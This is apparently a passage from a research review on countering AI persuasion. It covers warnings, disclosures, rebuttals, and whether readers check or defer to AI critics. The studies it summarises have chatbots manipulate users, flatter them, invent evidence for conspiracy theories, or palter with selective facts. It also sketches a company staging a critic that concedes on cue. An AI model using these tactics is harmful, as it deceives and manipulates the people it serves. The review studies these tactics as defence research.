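The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw this disclosure argued more with the chatbot in their heads and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They didn't leave the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people without a label.

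Like DISARM, this disclosure uses information from the persuader. A covert propaganda operation would not publish its instructions, and a dishonest campaign could publish false ones. An honest campaign that complied might lose half its influence while a dishonest one kept all of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

A general warning avoids this problem because it requires no cooperation from the persuader. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), participants read a few sentences before talking to a chatbot, explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

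Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both chatbots usually argued against the participant's initial view. Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%. Some people in the second experiment were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, but this had no detectable extra effect.

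The estimate of about half depends partly on how the results are averaged. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points on a 100-point scale, warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. This suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two averages weight the topics differently.

Across these studies, warning people that a system might be trying to change their minds made them resist, while telling them what the system was had little effect. If a general warning is enough, the defence is easy to apply, because readers don't need to know anything about the particular chatbot they are using. However, the warning doesn't help them tell a misleading chatbot from an accurate one.

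### When a warning lowers trust but not influence

Some warnings made people think less of a chatbot without clearly reducing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that always treated their behaviour as justified. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another version of the banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

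Both banners reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But people who saw them remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. A third banner, which stated only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from the banners. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment also can't show how much influence the chatbot had.

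A shopping experiment had a similar result. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot got people to choose a sponsored product about 61% of the time. With an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

One possible reason for the contrast with politics is that people can resist a political argument by keeping their existing opinion. To resist flattery about a dispute, they have to accept that they may have behaved badly. A shopper who distrusts a recommendation still has to choose something, and the warning doesn't identify the better product.

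### When the persuader is right

In most of these experiments the persuader was manipulative or one-sided. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a warning against a persuader instructed to tell the truth. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six common economic misconceptions, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. ChatGPT then tried to persuade each person of the view most academic economists hold. The researchers told it not to fabricate evidence, but to choose its arguments and tone for maximum effect.

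Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

Without a message, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger message it fell by 0.86, so the message reduced persuasion by 28%. The shorter version reduced it by 23%. Without a message, 34.4% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger one.

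These messages didn't discuss immigration, rent control or any of the other topics, so people became more resistant without seeing any critique of the arguments. Those who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. Participants in the UK disclosure experiment had also reported more counterarguing. A hint of political bias can lead people to dispute accurate claims too, so arguing with a chatbot doesn't show that someone is evaluating it well. Opponents of an AI critic could also suggest that it is politically biased instead of answering its objections.

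A fourth group read that AI systems might be biased in some unspecified way despite efforts to make them balanced. This notice had almost no effect on persuasion, unlike the literacy warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. The wording may explain the difference, since the notice described a flaw that companies try to correct, while the literacy warning mentioned deliberate manipulation. General warnings may also weaken accurate arguments less than they weaken misleading ones. Separating these explanations would require testing the same warning against both accurate and misleading persuaders, which none of the studies in the table did.

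| Experiment | What the warning told people | Effect on persuasion | Was there an honest adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and hidden incentive in each reply | 78% less | No |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | The suspected type of manipulation | 18 percentage points less compliance | No, though 18 of 28 turns were ordinary help |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | About half | No |
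| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can manipulate people | 48% less | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may flatter them | No reliable change | No |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The chatbot favours the other party | 28% less | Yes, but no dishonest one for comparison |

A warning that makes a chatbot less persuasive, whether it is right or wrong, can help or harm readers, depending on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a conversation moves a reader 12 points towards the truth when the chatbot is right and 12 points away from it when the chatbot is wrong, and a warning halves both effects. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, the warning prevents as much learning as error. If it is wrong in one conversation out of ten, the warning prevents 6 points of error and 54 points of learning over ten conversations.

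More generally, let *q* be the share of conversations with a warning in which the persuader is wrong. Let *a* be the error that the warning prevents in each of those conversations, and *b* the learning that it prevents in each of the others. The warning helps on average only if:

qa > (1 − q)b

When q is 0.1, the error a warning prevents in a bad conversation has to be more than nine times the learning it prevents in a good one. This treats a point of error and a point of lost learning as equally bad, which understates the harm if the error could make someone lose their savings. A general warning is therefore easier to justify where most persuaders are dishonest or the possible harm is severe than on every conversation with a mostly reliable assistant.

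A critic can improve this balance by appearing only when manipulation is likely, which raises q. Everyone who saw DISARM's warnings was talking to a manipulative chatbot, but DISARM relied on the chatbot's own plan to achieve this. Alternatively, a critic can reduce b by giving readers something they can check, so that a mistaken warning does less harm.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which they interpret as a sign that their warning was somewhat targeted. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that trust in a chatbot can fall while its influence stays about the same, so stated trust is a poor guide to how people will respond to an accurate argument. Orchinik and Rand leave the question of discernment to future work. The DISARM experiment measured trust again after telling everyone about the manipulation. People who had used DISARM became more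 doubtful that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart, while the views of people who had not used it hardly changed.

Better evidence on discernment comes from outside persuasive conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people the tricks of misinformation in advance improved their discernment without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique, but helped them tell true content from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed content such as social media posts, which can't adapt to a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

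Live warnings can also improve discernment, at least when they concern particular claims. Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, report this effect in a test of a wearable fact-checker that nudges people in real time. Like a rebuttal given afterwards, a device that responds to each claim can treat a speaker's true and false statements differently, whereas a warning about the speaker affects them all. However, mistaken alerts in the experiment could turn people away from accurate information.

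## Experiments with rebuttals after a misleading message

A rebuttal can answer the particular claims in a misleading message, but it usually arrives after the reader has absorbed them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people still rely on false information to some extent even after a clear and credible correction. They call this the *continued influence effect*. A rebuttal that follows the message therefore has to undo a belief as well as supply a missing fact.

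### Correcting what a chatbot has taught

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections to beliefs that an AI had just strengthened. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, usually for five to ten minutes. In every experiment except the third, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

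The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

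When the chatbots were free to lie, those arguing for the truth were not consistently more persuasive on average than those arguing against it, but they did produce more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The researchers then corrected everyone they had assigned to a misleading chatbot. These participants read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information, then immediately talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident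 that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, reached 99% after talking to the misleading chatbot, and dropped to 10% after the correction.

The misleading conversation may still have had some effect after the correction. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while people who were misled and then corrected ended about half as far below theirs. The comparison is rough because the two debunking conversations used different instructions and different versions of the model.

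The correction also had advantages that an ordinary critic would lack. Everyone who received the rebuttal also received a notice saying they had been misled, which a dishonest campaign would not admit to its targets. The experiments therefore can't separate the effects of the rebuttal and the notice. The correcting model could also read the persuader's instructions. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction, so it is unclear whether its effect would have lasted as long as the false belief.

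Despite these advantages, the fourth experiment is some of the best evidence that a critic can help even when it is weaker than the persuader. The critic was still GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, but its corrections reversed the false beliefs that much newer models had created. However, the newer models' arguments were easy to rebut. When these models argued for a conspiracy theory, about 41% of Claude's factual claims were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

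The same experiment also gave the corrective conversation to people who had heard the case against their theory, a check that most of the warning studies lacked. The conversation preserved the effect of what they had heard, so this critic undid misleading persuasion without undoing accurate persuasion. However, the critic had access to the persuader's instructions, which showed the side the persuader had taken, and a critic that had to work this out might do worse.

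A correction also has to reach the people who were misled. If a misleading chatbot raises belief by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2, the correction must reach about 71% of them to return their average belief to its starting point. With the second experiment's figures, the share is about 77%. Few everyday corrections are likely to reach so many, especially when the persuasion took place in private chats.

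### When the persuader has to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its effect by about 60% when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but hardly changed its effect when it argued against one. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%.

In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was told to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which accounts for part of the reduction.

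When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice called *paltering*. In the swimming pool example, a chatbot would palter if it correctly reported that the neighbouring town was £2 million better off after closing its pool but left out the land sale. A critic that checks claims one at a time would find nothing false, so it would have to detect the omission, which is harder.

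Only the people who run a persuasive AI can give it such an instruction, so this protects readers more from careless operators than from dishonest ones. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had the instruction. When it was supposed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and lowered belief by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied at least 88% of the time, so a dishonest campaign could use one of those models instead.

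### A short debunking compared with a warning about AI

Costello and colleagues discredited the source and rebutted its claims at the same time. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately in experiments with 1,223 Americans.

In the first experiment, 603 people read an article. Most read a one-sided piece by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Some people first read a 174-word passage on why AI-generated text can be biased or false. After the article, others saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Neither warning reduced the article's influence on people's answers to questions about the economy. The longer passage did lower trust in AI-generated information in general, so here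 too trust fell without a clear loss of influence.

For the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers had ChatGPT write misleading arguments with invented experts and statistics. They lengthened the advance warning to 301 words and mentioned fabricated evidence in it. They also wrote a 77-word debunking, in which they summarised common criticisms of the theory and told readers that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading.

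The debunking reduced the misleading article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Only people who received both gave answers that were statistically indistinguishable from those of a control group that had not read the article.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who got only the warning distrusted the article but knew too little economics to find its flaws. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that debunking works better than warning, because the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 100 people, so the article may also have had some undetected influence on people who got both the warning and the debunking.

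The outcome is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because participants rated statements such as the claim that lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit all of society, which is partly political opinion. Nobody read the debunking after an accurate article, so the experiment can't show whether it would also have turned people against sound arguments.

The debunking might have worked better if it had been longer and had answered each of the article's seven misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues note that detailed corrections are usually more effective. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, similarly studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election and found that conversations in which an AI answered each person's own claims reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.

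### The role of facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated which parts of an AI rebuttal make it effective. Participants already believed a conspiracy theory, with average confidence of about 80 out of 100. In the first experiment, GPT-4 argued against each person's theory, and the researchers varied one feature of the conversation at a time across groups.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
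|---|---|
| Standard rebuttal | 10.9 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| Instruction to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies of about half the length | 13.8 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the rebuttal. Without them, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

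The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Halving the rebuttal's length or revealing the AI's aim may therefore have caused a smaller loss that went undetected. The result for revealing the aim is compatible with a loss of up to six points, so it does not contradict the British experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved the chatbot's effect.

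The shorter replies contained a third fewer claims but showed no sign of being less effective. In the Oxford experiments, by contrast, persuaders that made more factual claims were more persuasive, which seemed to favour whichever side could write the most. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. If so, that is another reason why a critic need not answer every claim.

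The critic may also work without a conversation. In their second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message written for the individual reader lowered belief by 11.8 points. A full conversation lowered it by 14.6 points, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs and the change in the control group, the researchers estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, though it could be as low as 58%. In 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages, so a message had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. A critic that can only attach a note to a post would therefore be less persuasive than one that can hold a conversation, but it would probably keep more than half of the effect.

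Other research on style has found similar results. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, replies that used evidence made people more open to other views than emotional replies did. A respectful tone also helped, but whether the argument came from someone in the reader's own party made no significant difference. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports that health corrections did slightly better when they acknowledged the opposing argument before refuting it.

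Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that AI rebuttals can reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are still emerging, even though facts may be scarce at that stage. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports one such test, with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Early rebuttals could be especially valuable if beliefs harden with time, and the effects of successful rebuttals may last. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the reduction in belief was much the same two months later. However, that experiment concerned beliefs that people already held, so it doesn't show how long a correction lasts against a belief that a chatbot has just created.

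Facts matter, but readers do not necessarily check them. The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories also used apparent facts, many of them invented. In the first two of the four experiments, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the honest one's and said it gave them more new information. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four, overall ratings slightly favoured the honest chatbot.

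### How people receive opposing views from an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite view. The partner was always a language model, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to think that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

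*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found a similar openness to written messages. Participants read an argument against their own position, such as a case against vaccination if they supported vaccines. The text was the same whoever they thought had written it, but those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. They considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human author. Tormala warns in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that people are more receptive to AI whether or not the information is accurate.

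A reader who argues less may give a correct rebuttal a fairer hearing, but will also raise fewer objections to a misleading chatbot. Trust in AI similarly made the rebuttals in *Just the Facts* somewhat more effective, although they also worked on people with little trust. In the experiments in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the chatbot took.

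The advantage of being an AI may also depend on the subject. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who had negative views of the vaccine. Belief in the theories fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI saw it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide, and there was no evidence that they argued with it less.

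The size of this difference is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group. They also note that in 2025 Boissin and colleagues found no meaningful difference between human and AI labels in an experiment where people chose conspiracy theories on any subject. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have since become warier of AI, particularly on questions about their own health. The review article *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes other experiments in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

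If such labels do weaken health corrections, a public health agency would be at a disadvantage because it would have to disclose that its critic is an AI, while a dishonest campaign could present its chatbot as a worried parent or a nurse.

### Two chatbots and one reader

Very few experiments have exposed the same people to two chatbots that try to persuade them in opposite directions. The debate experiments come close, but the judges knew they had to decide between two sides. In the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot gave the corrections, but the first had no chance to reply. In everyday use, a reader could take the second chatbot's objection back to the first and ask for an answer.

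*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow (2025)* added a second chatbot to the conversation in an experiment with 480 people in Japan. The first chatbot encouraged the participant to do something, and the second could raise counterarguments to what the first had just said. As the title indicates, people tended to follow when the second chatbot gave in. A critic that concedes too easily could therefore be worse than no critic.

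In a smaller experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots (2026)* found that 59% changed their opinion after discussions with chatbots that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% in a balanced condition. Hearing both sides may have weakened the persuasion, but the result does not show which group ended up better informed, because a change of opinion is not necessarily an error.

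Costello and colleagues think honest chatbots might win such a contest in public, even if they have no advantage in changing private beliefs. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote one social media post before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The misleading chatbots increased the share willing to post in support by no more than 9 points. People may be more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim under their own names than about believing it. But each participant had heard only one side before writing the second post, and nobody published anything.

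## Evidence on whether people check the critic or defer to it

Most of the experiments so far measured how far beliefs moved after a rebuttal or a warning, which can't show whether people checked the critic or deferred to it. Researchers can tell the two apart by having the critic raise bad objections, because people who check will reject some of them and people who defer will accept them. They can also record whether anyone opens the sources, or take the critic away and test whether people judge new claims better on their own. Another test is to make checking easier and see whether people catch more of the critic's mistakes, which would show that at least some of them are checking.

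Each of the closest studies covers part of this question, and most tested AI systems that check facts or give advice rather than critics that answer a persuader.

### When the critic is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using the version of ChatGPT available at the time. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to judge. Some worked unaided, while others read Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with a short explanation.

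People judged claims correctly 59% of the time unaided, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. People who read its explanations were right 87% of the time when its verdict was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, unaided people were right 49% of the time and people with the passages 54%.

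These readers deferred to ChatGPT a lot, but they probably noticed some of its errors. On the claims that ChatGPT got right, its explanations raised their accuracy from 61% to 87%. If they had followed ChatGPT regardless of what it wrote, they would have had to follow it about two-thirds of the time to gain that much, and their accuracy on the claims it got wrong would have fallen to about 16%. It actually fell to 35%. The estimate is rough, since each group had only 16 people.

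Another group read ChatGPT's case for each claim beside its case against. They relied less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate than people who read the passages. One reason may be that ChatGPT argued whichever side the researchers requested. For example, one true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and had been visited by only one spacecraft. ChatGPT argued against it by citing proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had been there, and by saying that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim.

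Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared similar aids in a study of 162 people, who checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation by a language model.

| What people could read | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught |
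|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the explanations missed more than half of the errors. This doesn't show in their overall accuracy because they also accepted nearly every correct answer. They were as confident in their verdicts as the other groups were.

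The model that wrote the explanations had instructions to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes rejected a wrong one anyway. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they were relying on a critic that approved almost everything. A bad critic can also increase trust in the AI it is supposed to check. People who read the explanations rated their trust in the AI behind the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the article.

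The experiment shows what can happen when a critic's opinion replaces the source. It doesn't show that people prefer to defer, because those who read the explanations could not open the article. It also doesn't show how many people would open a source if they had one, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't looked at the material.

Gupta and colleagues let participants look things up when testing the wearable fact-checker. Thirty-four people watched short video clips containing true and false claims, once with a smartwatch and once without. The watch vibrated after a false claim and briefly displayed why it was false. The researchers controlled the watch and deliberately included about one mistake for every eight clips.

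On a seven-point scale, belief in true claims rose by about 1.5 points when the watch stayed still and fell by about 1 point when it vibrated by mistake. When the watch failed to vibrate for a false claim, belief hardly changed, so people don't seem to have taken the lack of a vibration as a sign that the claim was true, though there were only 14 such cases.

Gupta and colleagues also counted verification activities, such as pausing the video or searching the web, and found about ten per person with the watch and five without it. But the count with the watch included glances at its screen, and people spent no more time overall. Wearers who glance at the screen learn the fact-checker's verdict but don't test it, so the extra activity may have been deference rather than checking. However, one participant said that an alert against a firm belief would annoy them enough to look for proof that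 the watch was wrong. If people check only the objections they dislike, they will miss a critic's mistakes about views they don't hold.

### An adviser that is wrong every time

People should find it easiest to stop deferring to a source that is never right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

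In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the chatbot's answer.

| Fifth question | Did participants learn the correct answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
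| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

People who weren't shown the correct answers followed a chatbot about as often when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right (38% and 48%, a gap that could be due to chance). In the experiment with questions they were unsure about, they estimated that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors, so they had noticed some difference, but they followed it anyway. Even people who saw the correct answers, and who rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, adopted its next answer 61% of the time when they were unsure.

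The students in these experiments had no financial reward for being right, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, so they could check the chatbot only by thinking. People with more at stake and a search engine might do better.

Some participants in the experiment with confident answers received only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Hints changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. If people had been deferring to the chatbot only because it was an AI, the hint should have worked nearly as well. The arguments must have caused much of the difference, even though every argument on that final question was for a wrong answer. People can therefore follow an argument, find nothing wrong with it and accept it without verifying anything. This probably feels like checking to them, but it protects them little better than deference does.

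Readers who already know a subject are better at resisting a false argument, but they also need a critic least. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they estimated that chatbots had almost no advantage in arguing for the truth when people were 50% confident in their own answers, and an advantage of about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident.

### Critics that give way

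In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, the Japanese experiment with 480 people, a chatbot encouraged participants to eat regular or balanced meals. A second chatbot, Yuu, joined most participants as a fellow listener and raised doubts. Yuu either kept raising doubts for all five turns or agreed with the persuader on its third turn. Some of the people who saw Yuu agree had chatted with it beforehand, in a friendly way, about their habits.

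When Yuu held out, people's attitudes moved 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, than those of people who faced the persuader alone. This protection disappeared when Yuu conceded. Compared with having no second chatbot, attitudes then moved 0.27 points more if Yuu and the participant had a friendly chat first and 0.16 points less if they did not, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment shows that the friendly chat made Yuu's concession more influential, but it doesn't establish that a critic that concedes is worse than no critic.

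People rated afterwards how far they had accepted the advice at each turn, and their ratings rose sharply at the point where Yuu agreed. Yuu's instructions made it agree then whatever the persuader had said, so its agreement was no evidence that the advice was good. The advice was sensible, so Yuu's resistance made people less receptive to good advice.

A dishonest company could exploit this by running both chatbots. Its critic would raise a few doubts, let the persuader answer them, and then say it was convinced. Readers would think the argument had survived scrutiny, and might trust it more than if they had read the persuader alone. If a critic states which fact changed its verdict, readers have some protection because they can look up that fact themselves.

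A critic's concessions are informative when it makes them for the right reasons. The chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had instructions to defend their assigned answers, but they conceded in 119 conversations, and in 118 of those the assigned answer was false. People responded sensibly to concessions. When a chatbot disagreed with them and then conceded, they adopted its original answer only 8% of the time, compared with 71% when it didn't concede.

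All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. The newer GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, although it too defended false answers, so a reader could not tell from its refusal to concede whether it was right. Training a critic never to concede would remove one of the few signs that its objection has failed.

### The cost of checking

People may defer because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. A simple model of this choice is that a reader should check a critique when:

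(chance that the critic is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (cost of acting on the mistake) > cost of checking

If a critic is wrong one time in ten, checking reveals nine in ten of its errors, and acting on an error costs the reader £20, then checking is worth £1.80 on average. That justifies spending 20 seconds on a highlighted line in a town's accounts, but probably not half an hour finding and reading the accounts. One resident loses almost nothing by being wrong about a swimming pool, so people have even less reason to check political claims than claims about what to buy.

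Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI that suggested the way out. In easy mazes, explaining the suggestion did not make people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. In harder mazes it did, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to understand or when they could earn more for a correct answer.

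This suggests that deference is partly a choice and that a critic's designers can change it. But a maze is much easier to check than most political claims, since anyone can see whether a route runs into a wall.

The maze results help explain why people missed so many errors when they read a model's explanation in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The explanation was the quickest aid to use, but it mainly made it easier to reach a verdict, while the three paragraphs made it easier to find a mistake. A critic meant to get readers to check should therefore use its few words to show where the evidence is, even if a fluent summary would be more pleasant to read.

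Another approach is to force people to think, for example by making them wait or give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such methods in 2021. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the results, people relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. They also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which would make such a critic hard to sell.

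Later evidence is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues required people to write a reply and detected no benefit. They cite an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three methods of forcing people to think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Asking questions may work better. In a 2023 experiment that they also cite, Danry and colleagues found that people judged arguments more accurately when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it explained the flaw. A critic could ask where the £2 million came from and link to the accounts, instead of stating that it came from a land sale.

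Little evidence exists on how well people judge claims once they no longer have the critic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who used AI advice retained knowledge only if they had actively considered the advice rather than just accepting it. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge another, but the result was inconclusive. A critic may help people judge the claims it answers without making them better at judging later ones.

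### When deference is reasonable

Nobody can verify most of what they believe. A patient who takes a doctor's advice without reading the medical research is usually acting sensibly, because the doctor has relevant training, colleagues and regulators can examine the doctor's record, and doctors face penalties for negligence. One participant who tried the fact-checking watch said they would not use it in a hospital because they trusted the medical profession.

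People can also get better answers by deferring than by judging for themselves. If the people in the experiment by Si and colleagues had copied every one of ChatGPT's verdicts, they would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than they were after reading its explanations or the Wikipedia passages. But in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, accepting every AI answer would have scored 70%, well below the 86% that people achieved with the article. Deferring makes sense when the critic is more accurate than the reader would be after as much checking as they would realistically do.

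To apply this rule, the reader has to know how accurate the critic is. The experiments with always-wrong chatbots show that people can learn this to some extent when they find out the correct answers, but hardly at all when they don't. People rarely find out the correct answer in a political argument, so an outside body would have to test the critic on questions with known answers and publish the results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues make a related argument for independent audits, which is that a system that comments on a chatbot's replies is itself a second layer of persuasion.

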